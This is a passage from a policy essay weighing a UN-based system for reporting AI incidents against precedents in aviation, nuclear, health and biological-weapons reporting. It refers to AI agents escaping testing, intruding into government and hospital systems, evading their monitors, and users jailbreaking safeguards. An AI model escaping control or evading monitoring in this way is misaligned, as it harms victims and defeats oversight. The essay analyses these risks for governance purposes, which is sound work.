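Companies have legal reasons to withhold the details of an incident. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to somebody trying to prevent a repeat. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The commentary in National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to protect themselves as far as the law allows from having to hand over the findings. That advice is sensible for a company, but it will reduce the detail in case reports.

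Mandatory reporting would not remove this fear and might add to it. A law can compel a company to report within 72 hours that an agent got into a portal, but it can't easily compel a frank explanation of why, four months later. Wei and Heim's advice to keep systems for learning apart from systems for accountability is harder to follow for AI than it sounds, because the same few engineers have the information both systems need.

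### How facts about air accidents reach a UN agency

Most airlines and aircraft makers are private firms too, and they hold most of the facts about how an aircraft was built and flown. Accident reports still reach the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation.

If an American-built airliner belonging to a Kenyan airline crashes in India, the airline tells the Indian authorities. India must then notify Kenya, the United States and ICAO with as little delay as possible. India leads the investigation because the crash happened on its territory. Kenya and the United States may each appoint a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline and the manufacturer. India should send a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to publish the final one within a year. It also sends accident data in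 a standard form to ICAO, which keeps a database.

So one procedure produces a quick notification, a case report and a pooled record. ICAO receives what governments have already obtained under their own laws, so it doesn't have to extract anything from the manufacturer. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

Under the same arrangement, Australia would have led the Medicare investigation because the intrusion happened on an Australian server. The United States would have had the right to take part because the agent came from there, and OpenAI's engineers could have attended as advisers. Instead, the Australian government had to arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco. It then set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, gaps in its reporting law and whether OpenAI had broken any Australian law, which government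 sources thought unlikely.

The aviation procedure relies on several things that AI lacks. A crashed airliner is hard to miss, so India can learn of a crash without a report from the manufacturer. Aviation law requires airliners to carry flight recorders, and investigators take charge of them after a crash. An AI company owns its logs and decides how long to keep them, regardless of what the American agencies recommend.

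Air accident investigators also have legal powers to demand evidence. The outside experts who examined the Hugging Face attack worked with OpenAI's cooperation. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the organisations involved, told Californian legislators in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The Californian panel suggested licensing the auditors and having state officials assign their work. That would make them a little more like air accident investigators, but only in California.

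Aviation regulators can also ground an aircraft type whose maker hides a defect, and airlines earn nothing from grounded planes. No American regulator has comparable power over a frontier model during training. This may be the largest difference, because companies are usually more candid with a regulator that can stop them operating.

The aviation record has flaws. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, Indonesia led the investigation and published a preliminary report within a month. Boeing still knew far more than the airlines about the flight-control software involved. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, after the same software again pushed the nose down. A good procedure gets the known facts to other governments quickly, but it can't guarantee that the manufacturer has explained what they mean.

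Reports in aviation also come from many people besides the manufacturer. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the American regulator's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff added details to cases others had already filed. In AI, reports could come from victims, cloud providers, auditors and the companies' own employees. The Californian panel wants to extend legal protection for whistleblowers to contractors and former staff, which would help when a company notices an incident and decides to say nothing, but not during the 54 days when, as far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI had noticed the Medicare intrusion.

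### A problem for every government channel

The sceptics are right that governments cannot report what companies don't tell them, but this is a weakness of all government reporting, not just reporting to the UN. If a company tells nobody about an incident, the White House won't know about it either, and cannot share it with Kerry's small groups of capable states or over the line between Washington and Beijing. A national law requiring companies to report would give governments more information to share through any of these channels, including one that ran through the UN.

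The UN does add another point where facts can get lost, since governments would choose what to pass on. Most UN members can't fix the earlier steps by themselves because they have no frontier companies to regulate. The United States has the most important ones, so its law matters more than the laws of many other countries combined.

Other countries have some power, however. OpenAI and Anthropic want to sell their products in Australia, and the Australian government plans to pass a law on AI standards in early 2027. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, has said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place. If the law required any company selling AI services in Australia to report harm its systems did there, including harm done by models still in testing, the government would no longer depend on an American authority to pass the news on. Thirty countries with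 such laws could keep a UN office informed of harm on their own territory, though the logs needed for full case reports would still be in California.

Passing national reporting laws first therefore matters more than the choice of international body. Aviation's treaty procedure relies on national investigators and reporting duties, and an AI agreement could do the same by requiring each country to pass a reporting law before joining. Without that condition, the agreement would oblige many governments to share facts they have no means of obtaining.

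## Whether the details are too dangerous to circulate

Even if a law made an AI company give its government the full facts, officials would still have to decide how much to tell the other 192 members of the UN. They might know how somebody broke into a system, which biological question a model had answered, or which flaw was still unfixed. These facts make a report useful, but attackers would want them too. Sceptics think so many states could never keep them secret, so governments would either help attackers or send reports with too little detail to learn from.

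### The risk from more readers

The more people who can read a report, the more likely it is to leak. As a rough calculation, suppose a UN office lets five officials from each of the 193 member states read its reports, which makes 965 readers. Suppose each reader independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a given report in any year, through carelessness or on purpose. The chance of at least one leak within a year is then 1 − 0.999^965, or about 62%. If two governments shared the report among ten officials, it would be about 1%.

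Nobody knows the real odds, and officials in the same ministry don't act independently. But the calculation also shows that how long information stays dangerous matters as much as how many people read it. If a warning is dangerous for only three days, until hospitals have changed a setting, the chance that any of the same 965 readers leaks it in that time is less than 1%. Instructions for getting past a model's safeguards could stay dangerous for years.

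Several UN members carry out cyberattacks themselves, and their officials would have the same right to log in as any other member's, so they wouldn't need a leak to get the details. This is harder to fix than carelessness, because better security doesn't keep out authorised readers.

Governments also worry about exposing themselves. A report on an escaped agent shows rivals what the model can do, perhaps before the company has released it. OpenAI's first notice about the Hugging Face attack revealed the existence of an unreleased model. When a country reports an attack on its hospitals, its rivals also learn which software the hospitals run and how long the hospitals took to notice.

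### What an alert can leave out

How much these worries matter depends on what a report has to contain. In the hospital example, suppose the home government of the company whose agent escaped has unusually good information and writes down everything it knows under eight headings. The table shows who needs each item, and what would remain in an alert and in a later case report if every UN member could read both documents.

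| Field | Who needs it | In the alert? | In the case report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is happening, where and since when | Receiving governments, within a day | Yes | Yes |
| Name and version of the booking software | Receiving governments, within a day | Yes | Yes |
| Setting that closes the flaw | Receiving governments, within a day | Yes | Yes |
| Signs that the agent has been inside a system | Receiving governments, within a day | Yes | Yes |
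| Whose agent it is, whether anybody ordered the attack, and whom to call | Receiving governments, within a day | Yes | Yes |
| How the flaw works | Only the maker of the booking software | No | After a repair |
| How the agent got past the company's controls, with full logs | Only the investigators | No | Summary |
| What made the model behave this way, and what else it can do | Only the investigators | No | No |

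The alert includes only five of the eight fields, but its readers could not have used the other three that night. The case report includes the same five, but four months later most of that information is old. By then people want to know why the agent escaped and whether their own controls would have stopped it, and most of the answer is in the last two fields. Without those, they would learn only that the company's monitoring had missed the escape and that the company had since improved it. That may be enough for a minister, but an engineer at another AI company would need to know what the monitoring had missed.

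The table may understate how much of a case report can be made public. OpenAI and outside investigators published long accounts of the Hugging Face attack, which show that a good deal can be. But OpenAI decided what to put in its own account, and readers can't easily tell how much it left out.

The five fields in the alert also carry a risk. A skilled attacker who learns which setting closes a flaw can often work out where the flaw is, and some hospitals will take days to change the setting. The sender has to accept that risk because the escaped agent is already using the flaw. Withholding the alert would leave every hospital exposed to the agent in order to hide the flaw from other attackers, who might never have tried to use it.

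A sender that limits the alert to those fields has little reason to keep it secret for long. It could alert hospitals a few hours before publishing. Hugging Face and OpenAI both issued public notices in July while they were still investigating. A government willing to publish an alert the next morning risks little by sending it to 193 states the night before.

This holds only if a setting can close the flaw. If nothing can, attackers learn where to look from an alert that names the software, and hospitals can protect themselves only by disconnecting their booking systems. The sender might still decide to warn hospitals, but it should speak to the software's maker first.

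Biology is a harder case. Suppose a model has given a user accurate help with a dangerous pathogen. The question and answer will stay dangerous because, unlike a software flaw, the biology cannot be fixed. Even the general topic could be a hint. The user's local police need to know who he is, and other AI companies need to know what kind of request got past the safeguards. Most of the 193 governments could not act on either piece of information that day. An alert to all of them would therefore be only a sentence or two long, and the useful details would go to a handful of recipients.

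### When details can wait for a repair

Software companies and security researchers already have a routine for handling dangerous details, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and they agree on a date for publication. The maker writes a repair and customers install it before the researcher publishes the details for others to learn from. A common limit is ninety days, after which many researchers publish even if the maker hasn't finished, because otherwise a company could ignore the flaw and rely on their silence.

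In the hospital example, the booking software's maker would hear how the flaw works on the first night, and everyone else about three months later. A case report four months after the attack could then explain the flaw. So for an ordinary software flaw, the danger of the details only justifies delaying part of the case report.

A weakness in an AI model may have no such repair. When a programmer makes a mistake in booking software, somebody can find the faulty lines and rewrite them. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that the company sets through training, and no engineer can pick out the few that make it attack hospitals. The company can train the model further, which takes time and may not remove the behaviour. It can also add a filter that blocks the requests it knows about, until a user finds another way to phrase them. Despite significant advances in training, models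 remained vulnerable to such "jailbreaking", according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

The same trick may also work on several companies' models, so there may be no single maker to tell. If one of those models is available for download, people who have copies can keep using the old version whatever its maker does. Keeping the method secret for ninety days then achieves little, because afterwards the sender must either keep it secret indefinitely or publish something that still works.

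Published accounts could also end up in the training data for later models. An agent might then learn from a UN case report how an earlier agent evaded its monitors. Companies could filter out such accounts, but only if they knew which ones to look for.

Investigators can avoid part of this problem by describing a weakness by its type and effects. The entry "A user got past the safeguards over several conversations" gives an attacker very little, but an analyst with 50 similar entries would know that companies should stop checking each conversation in isolation. A pooled record of such entries can therefore safely include weaknesses that nobody has repaired, while a full case report can do so only if it goes to a few trusted readers.

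### What rivals can agree on

Bucknall and colleagues asked more broadly how far rivals such as the United States and China could work together on AI safety without harming themselves. They considered four kinds of work: methods of verifying claims about AI systems, shared protocols, shared infrastructure, and ways of testing models. For each, they asked whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm.

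They count standards for AI incidents as protocols. They judge protocols and verification to be easier for rivals to cooperate on than the other two areas, because governments that write a standard together are mostly writing down what they all know already, and don't necessarily have to give up any secrets. They could agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to be reported, and which facts should go to whom. The left-hand columns of the table above would be a standard of this kind, and two rivals could agree on them without filling in a form.

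Bucknall and colleagues also describe a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Both countries benefited if neither had an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

Their favourable conclusion covers only the blank reporting form, not completed reports. They think data on incidents the public never heard about may be crucial for estimating risk, but they do not examine whether rivals could safely exchange it. Other parts of their analysis suggest this would often be difficult. A study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, could require that country to disclose how the infrastructure works. Techniques for getting a model to perform its best in tests could help a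 rival improve its own models. A frank case report on an escaped agent could easily contain both kinds of information.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, deals with the completed form, but within one country. The paper proposes an American law requiring AI companies to notify a single government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The notice would briefly describe what happened, what the effects were and what the company had done about it. The company would provide logs and access to the model later, when the agency investigated the cause.

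Ortega imagines a criminal using a model to write deceptive messages to staff at an electricity grid. Six hours after discovering this, the AI company phones the agency, which warns the grid and gives the police details that could identify the criminal. Twenty days later, the agency demands the complete record of his exchanges with the model and finds that he used a new jailbreak. It turns the jailbreak into tests that AI companies must run before releasing a model.

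Each recipient therefore gets only the information it can act on, and only the agency sees everything. The tests deliberately spread dangerous details, but only to companies that can strengthen their own models against them. This is the same division as in the hospital table, and it suggests that secrecy depends more on leaving details out of what most people receive than on locking up the one complete report.

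Ortega does not set rules on classifying reports, publishing them or sharing them with other countries, so a government that wanted to send them to the UN would have to write its own. The proposed definition of an incident would make sharing awkward. Before releasing a model, a company would have to argue in writing that the model poses no threat to national security, for instance because it can't help an amateur attack a power station. Any event that weakens one of those claims is an incident. Each report would therefore show that a model could do something its maker had said it couldn't, or that a safeguard had failed, and even a one-line summary would interest a rival. A government could reduce the problem by telling other countries what harm had occurred but not which claim had turned out to be wrong.

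### How two nuclear databases limit their readers

Governments have shared sensitive reports with many other governments for decades. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database covers nuclear and other radioactive material that people have stolen, smuggled, lost or found. Participation is voluntary, and 145 states take part. They reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

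The IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023) divide an incident report into two parts. Part 1 contains basic facts such as the date, the place, the type of incident, the material and whether anyone recovered it. Part 2 is a narrative account of the incident. Participating states normally receive both parts, but the reporting state can withhold Part 2 for as long as it likes. International organisations with access to the database, which include Interpol and the World Customs Organisation according to Nuclear Engineering International, never receive Part 2. The public sees only general statistics.

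Each state can give up to five people access to the database, which makes at most 725 national users, though they may pass reports to colleagues who need them. Users log in with a password and a one-time code. The IAEA treats the contents as restricted, a label for information whose release could cause "inconvenience and embarrassment", among other things. It protects the most sensitive details mainly by storing confidential documents elsewhere, which is the safest arrangement if some users are careless or hostile.

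Even so, the database produces useful findings. Of the 4,626 incidents, 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, and almost 55% of those took place during transport. These figures give a government reason to guard its shipments better while being of very little use to a thief.

The IAEA runs a website for urgent messages about nuclear emergencies, separate from its database. The database isn't meant for alerts, and although the IAEA encourages states to report to it within 24 hours, the agency admits that they rarely do. An AI office could likewise send alerts through one system and keep its pooled record in another, with different secrecy rules for each.

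According to NucNet, only 34 of the 145 states reported incidents in 2025, for a total of 236. That was up from 147 incidents the year before, when the IAEA counted 32 reporting states, but the IAEA attributed the rise to late reports of older events. Some of the other 111 states may have lost no radioactive material and had nothing to report, but other members can't tell which had no incidents, which failed to notice them and which chose not to report them.

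A second system shares far more detail with far fewer countries. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) jointly run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, where countries report faults and mistakes at nuclear power plants. Their *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience* (2020) lists 35 participants, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. By 2022 there were 37, according to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*.

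These case reports describe what happened, its causes and consequences, and what the plant has changed, often with photographs or diagrams. If the matter is urgent, a country can send a short version within a month. Each country names the people who may use the system, and they receive passwords on a need-to-know basis. The public has no access. The NEA and IAEA argue that this confidentiality makes people more open, because they can admit mistakes to other experts without the press reporting them.

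The two agencies do publish the general lessons every few years. For example, they found that 62% of the 246 reports from 2015 to 2017 involved human performance, such as staff not following a procedure. They also found events very similar to those of earlier years, which suggests that plants had not always acted on what they had read.

The number of reports peaked at 231 in 1985 and has since fallen to about 80 a year, or little more than two per country. The NEA and IAEA warn against treating the number as a measure of safety, so the fall could mean fewer events or less willingness to report them. GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety* notes that countries' contributions are often out of proportion to the number of plants they operate, and attributes this to local organisational problems. Thin reporting could therefore result from a lack of time to write the reports as well as from secrecy.

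Sceptics can object that nuclear reports are safer to share. An attacker who can't get into a plant has little use for a description of its faulty generator, but anybody with an internet connection can use a description of a software flaw, and an AI agent could try it on thousands of systems in a night. The nuclear reporting system therefore doesn't prove that 35 governments could be trusted with the full account of an escaped agent, but it does show that hostile governments will exchange candid reports about failures when they all operate the technology and can use the lessons.

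### What could safely go to every UN member

The danger of the details is a strong argument against sending full case reports to a body open to all countries. The explanation of how an agent escaped is the part most worth reading, but it is also the most useful to an attacker, and if it reveals a weakness in a model, it may never be safe to release. Full reports should go to the company's own regulator, the makers of any affected software, and perhaps a small group of governments with the expertise to use them.

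The argument is much weaker against alerts, because an alert about a software attack can usually leave out how the attack works and still tell hospitals what to do. The exceptions are flaws that have no fix yet and cases involving biology, where a message to every government would either be dangerous or contain almost no useful information.

This objection is weakest against a pooled record, because its users need the types, dates and effects of incidents more than the methods. The IAEA's two-part form would suit such a record, provided the second part stayed optional. A UN office could even refuse to accept the dangerous details, so that it would have none to leak.

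The disadvantages of that solution would fall mostly on countries without frontier companies. They would see only summaries, while a few governments kept the full reports. They would also have to trust those governments to remove only what was dangerous, and not what was merely embarrassing.

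## Whether politics would leave the system empty

Sceptics doubt that governments would use a UN reporting office, even if it could relay warnings quickly, its members had good reporting laws, and its forms left out the dangerous details. They expect the United States to stay out and withhold what it knows about its companies. They also expect the governments that do join to report very little, or to use each other's reports against one another.

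We can roughly estimate how much frontier AI the system would miss without the United States, but to judge how its members would behave, we have to look at how governments have treated older reporting systems.

Support for a UN role in AI also depends a good deal on which states propose it. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had proposed the draft, and its co-sponsors included Belarus and North Korea, as the Russian news site CNews reported. Nine months earlier, only the United States and Paraguay had voted against appointing the Scientific Panel. The difference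 was partly due to the text, because Western governments disliked its passages on sharing technology, but the draft probably also lost votes because of its sponsors.

### How much frontier AI would be missing

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. A cluster is a large group of chips that work together, and companies need one to train a frontier model. According to the report, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 in China and 13 elsewhere.

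The table shows what share of each total would belong to members if one or both countries stayed out.

| Who stays out | Computing power in member countries | Notable models from member countries |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 45% |
| China | 85% | 67% |
| Both | 10% | 12% |

Without the United States, the system would still include the makers of almost half the notable models. But China would account for 60% of the remaining computing power and 73% of the remaining models. It would therefore have to file most of the reports from developers' home governments, describing its companies' failures while its main rival described none. China might well decide that taking part was not in its interest. And American officials could easily argue against joining a body in which China was by far the largest AI power. They already distrust such bodies, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue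 on AI Governance Reveals* notes that countering Chinese influence in international institutions is a stated aim of American AI policy.

Computing power is only a rough guide to where incidents happen. UN News (2026) reported that the United States "possesses" three-quarters of it, but the Panel's figure refers to where the clusters are, and companies can rent them from abroad. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found the same split between the two countries in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They estimate that their data, which stop in March 2025, cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity. They think the distribution is broadly representative but warn that countries' shares could change dramatically.

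Even a perfect count of chips would be a poor measure of incidents. A huge cluster can run for months without trouble, and one careless test on a small part of it can let an agent escape. Once a company releases a model, people use it everywhere, and anyone who has downloaded one can run it on machines far too small to make the list of 500. The American share is therefore a much better guide to escapes during training and testing, which happen where the developers work, than to criminal misuse of finished models.

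The four incidents of 2026 in the earlier table, though a tiny sample, suggest that a UN system could lose more than three-quarters of its reports if the United States stayed out. American companies' models caused all four, and in three of them the victim was American too. Without the United States, only Australia could have reported as a victim, and it learned of the Medicare intrusion from OpenAI.

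### What other countries could still report

Countries where the harm occurs could fill some of the gap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 serious incidents happen in a year, 75 beginning at American companies and 25 in member countries. Assume, generously, that members report all of their own. Of the 75 American incidents, 30 do damage in member countries, and the victims notice half of them. The UN office then hears about 40 incidents. If the victims noticed all 30, it would hear about 55, so members could recover a good part of the loss by watching their own networks more closely. Even then, the office would learn the causes of only 25 incidents, because the American companies' logs would stay in the United States.

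Some countries would host the machines running a foreign model. Their governments could question the data centre's operator and perhaps obtain its traffic records, but not an explanation of why the model misbehaved. With downloadable models, the host country may know more than the developer's home government because, as the United Nations report points out, developers cannot monitor how people use them. If a clinic in Nairobi ran a Chinese model on its own computers and something went wrong, Kenya's government might be the only one with anything to report.

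Members might also send reports about other subjects. In an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discussed how differently rich and poor countries see the risks of AI. The Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile-money platforms and local languages. An office that received mostly such reports would do useful work but learn little about agents escaping from tests.

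Companies could report to the UN directly. Microsoft and Meta both joined the discussion when the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, although the American government stayed away, according to CSIS. Tanner and colleagues describe a newer commission, set up with a UN agency in July 2026, whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, a cause that executives can support without admitting to any failures. It would take more courage to report their own failures to the UN against the wishes of a government that regulates them and buys their products.

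The companies do publish some incidents, however. A UN office with permission to use public sources could have added all four incidents of 2026 to a pooled record without receiving anything from the US government.

### How the WHO learns what governments don't report

The World Health Organization already has such permission. China disclosed little about the SARS epidemic in its first months, in late 2002 and early 2003. Governments then rewrote the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on reporting disease, finishing in 2005. A government now has 48 hours to assess a worrying event, then 24 hours to notify the WHO if it might be an international emergency.

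The WHO can act before it receives that notice. It can pick up news from doctors, the press or another government and ask the country concerned to confirm it. That country should give a first reply within 24 hours. If it refuses to cooperate and the danger is serious enough, the WHO may share its information with other governments. Countries should also report risks they detect abroad, for instance when an infected traveller arrives. The WHO has said that more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources.

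The system partly worked at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China noticed a public statement by the Wuhan health authorities about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January 2020, received a reply on 3 January and alerted all its members on 5 January. Other governments had a warning within five days, even though China had not sent the first notice.

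The alert got through despite an unwilling government, but fuller information came much more slowly, and the case report never came. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by early January, but it did not become public until a team in Shanghai released it on 11 January. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. In June 2025, more than five years later, the WHO's advisers on the origins of the virus said that China had still not supplied much of the data they had requested.

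An AI office with similar powers could accept Australia's report that an agent had broken into a government portal, ask the United States to confirm it, and warn other members if it got no reply. Establishing the cause would be harder. Once a virus spreads, scientists in any country can collect samples and study it, but an AI agent may leave only a few traces on the victim's server while the model stays in the company's data centre.

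Prompt reporting can also hurt the country that reports. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, after its scientists identified it unusually quickly. Within days, many countries had stopped or restricted travel from southern Africa, and South African officials complained that the world was punishing them for good science. A government that reported an escaped AI agent could expect a similar response, such as a ban on its companies' models.

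In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO. His reasons included its handling of the pandemic and what he called its failure to show independence from its members' political influence. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. So the country that would matter most to an AI reporting system has left the best-known system for reporting disease. American diplomats are unlikely to expect a new body to be less politicised.

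### Forty years of biological declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975, gives a better idea of how much governments report when nobody can make them. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year on subjects including research laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and they later added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. The declarations are meant to reduce suspicion and, like an AI reporting system, they deal with technology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. The Convention has no agency to enforce it, and a support unit of four people collects the forms.

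A record 113 countries sent declarations in 2024, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The BWC had 189 members in 2025, so on that count about 60% reported and about 76 did not. For 2025, 108 declarations had arrived by 12 September, almost five months after the deadline. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) describes a fairly steady rise over the previous decade. The total first passed 100 in 2023, when 106 countries reported.

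The UN's website lists every country that has submitted a declaration, but publishes the document only if that country has agreed, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions*. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, says that restricted access to many declarations, low participation, doubts about accuracy and a lack of analysis have limited the declarations' value. The lack of analysis would be fairly cheap to fix, because a few full-time analysts could get more out of the declarations governments have been submitting since 1987.

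Accuracy is harder to ensure because the support unit cannot inspect anything. The Soviet Union sent declarations in the late 1980s while running an enormous secret biological weapons programme. According to CBW Events, even honest declarations don't contain enough detail to show whether a country is obeying the treaty.

Governments can use the form itself to accuse a rival. Russia has long claimed that the United States does military biological work in Ukraine, which the United States denies. Russia has also proposed changing the declarations to cover military biomedical activities that one member carries out on another's territory, a change clearly aimed at the United States. A member of an AI reporting system could likewise propose a box for "models tested against foreign networks", and its rivals would have to answer it or explain why they objected.

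Still, the number of declarations rose during years when relations between Russia and the West were terrible. At a recent annual meeting, a procedural dispute left members unable to discuss anything of substance. CBW Events reported that none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke explicitly supported Russia's position. The forms don't depend on such meetings, because governments send them straight to the support unit. An AI office would need to receive reports the same way, so that one government could not stop everybody's reports by blocking an agenda.

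The United States, Russia and China have all sent biological declarations for decades, which is some evidence against the claim that great powers will tell a UN body nothing about sensitive technology. But they choose what to put in a declaration and have a year to write it, so a declaration is much more like an entry in a pooled record than a case report.

### The IAEA in Ukraine

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, soon after they invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia and Ukraine regularly accuse each other of endangering the plant, according to an Azerbaijani news item, Report's *IAEA* (2025). The IAEA has stationed a team there and has kept reporting its findings. By mid-December 2025 it had issued 333 numbered updates on Ukraine, an average of well over one a week.

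The updates are useful partly because they are so dry. IAEA's *Update 333* reported that the plant had lost both of its external power lines on 13 December, leaving it without outside electricity for more than two hours, the twelfth such loss of the war. IAEA's earlier *Update 261* (2024) reported that the plant had lost its connection to its only remaining 750-kilovolt line for just over 30 hours because of "unspecified damage" about 17 kilometres away. IAEA's *Update 191* records that after explosions near another plant, Khmelnitsky, the agency's experts walked round the site, counted 26 broken windows and found no effect on nuclear safety. The agency passed on Ukraine's statement that it had shot down two drones nearby but made no accusation of its own.

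The IAEA's reports say which power line failed and for how long, but not who fired at it. This restraint is probably one reason both governments still let the agency in. The work has been dangerous. A drone destroyed the back of an IAEA vehicle while staff were changing shifts at the plant, though nobody was hurt, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear energy watchdog chief raises ‘serious’ safety concerns* (2025). Good reporting has not removed the threat, and in January 2026 the agency's head was still calling the war the world's biggest danger to nuclear safety, according to UN News' *UN watchdog warns Ukraine war remains world’s biggest threat to nuclear safety* (2026).

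The comparison only partly supports the case for UN reporting. The IAEA had decades of experience with inspections before the war, and its own staff can see the broken windows without relying on Russia to report them. A UN office for AI would have nobody inside OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory. Russia and Ukraine also both have good reason to fear a reactor accident, whereas a government may see some benefit in computer trouble at a rival's hospitals. An AI office could still copy the IAEA's wording by describing the damage, giving the time, and leaving out the culprit unless the evidence is strong and naming the culprit would help somebody.

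### When a report looks like a confession

A victim can easily report an incident without identifying the culprit, but the country where the agent started cannot.

A government that reports a disease outbreak may look careless, but nobody will think it has attacked them. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and the victim may be unable to tell the break-in from espionage. Suppose the American government writes to India, "An agent that one of our companies was testing has entered your hospitals' booking system." By sending this warning, the American government also admits that the attack came from the United States and that an American company failed to control its product.

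Lawyers would worry that reporting one incident could expose a government to legal claims over the next. Under international law, a government is not normally responsible for what a private company does unless it directed or controlled the company. But governments must not knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state. The International Court of Justice set out that principle in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships. If a government reports that an AI agent has attacked a hospital, and the same agent attacks another a week later, the report will be evidence that officials knew of the danger and did too little. A cautious legal adviser might therefore prefer that the company not tell the government about the first attack.

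The recipient might not believe the message anyway. "It was a rogue AI agent" would be a convenient excuse for an intelligence agency caught breaking into a ministry. A government that honestly admitted to an incident could therefore still be accused of spying, and a dishonest one could use the reporting system to spread its cover story. An office that forwards messages without checking them couldn't tell an honest report from a fabricated one.

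China complained about a related problem in August 2026. The month before, it had notified several Pacific countries a few hours before testing a missile from a submarine. A group of 41 countries then called on nuclear-armed states to give at least 24 hours' notice of such tests, with more detail. China's disarmament ambassador replied that its goodwill in giving notice should not be "hijacked by geopolitical calculations" (Gokce, 2026, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*). From Beijing's point of view, it had been criticised after reporting, though the other countries could fairly answer that a few hours' warning was too little.

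The United States signed that group's statement, which argued that notification arrangements "do not constrain any nation's military development or operational needs". If that is true of missiles, it is hard to see why a notice about an escaped agent would put American AI under global control. However, a government that gives notice of a missile launch planned the launch, so it isn't admitting a failure the way it would be if it reported an escaped agent.

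A UN system could avoid the problem for most alerts by letting the victim report, or by leaving out whose agent it was. It could remove the names of countries from a pooled record. Members could also agree that a report is not an admission of liability, much as air accident investigators work to prevent accidents without assigning blame. These measures would help little with a case report, because an account of how an agent got out has to say where it got out from. A government might admit this privately to the country it had harmed, as the planned channel between Washington and Beijing would allow, but it has far less reason to tell the other 192 UN members.

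### Starting without the United States

Supporters of a coalition, such as Chesterman and Hall, reply that a reporting system can begin with the countries that want it and add the United States later. The WHO's recent history gives them some support. In May 2025, after Trump had ordered the United States to withdraw, the other members adopted an agreement on pandemics. Changes to the Health Regulations took effect for most countries that September, although the United States had rejected them. The WHO has lost money and cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, but governments still send it reports.

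But the WHO was 76 years old when Trump signed his order, and already had staff, laboratories and a contact in almost every country. The Arms Trade Treaty may be a better guide to what happens when a system starts without its largest player. It took effect in 2014 and requires members to report on their trade in conventional weapons. The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, signed the treaty but never ratified it. In August 2026, at the members' twelfth conference, the European Union said that reporting was still low, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for arms trade transparency, backing global solutions to reporting failures*. It suggested that technical help could improve reporting, as could political outreach to address obstacles within individual countries.

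The absence of the United States can't fully explain the failures to report, because the governments involved had all joined. Some lack the staff to fill in the forms. But governments also gain less from reporting when the largest exporter's records are missing. CSIS made a similar point about AI, arguing that meaningful global governance is difficult without the leading holder of the technology.

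Supporters have a better argument, which is that American policy may change before a UN reporting office opens. If the office took as long to set up as the Global Dialogue did, it might open in mid-2029, after Trump's term ends in January of that year. American policy on this subject has changed before. The United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles during Trump's first term and led a UN resolution on AI in 2024. Trump's successor might keep the present policy, and the American position during the negotiations also matters, because governments that hope the United States will join later may agree to a weaker system now. Still, it would be odd to design an institution for the 2030s on the assumption that American politics will stay as it was in 2026.

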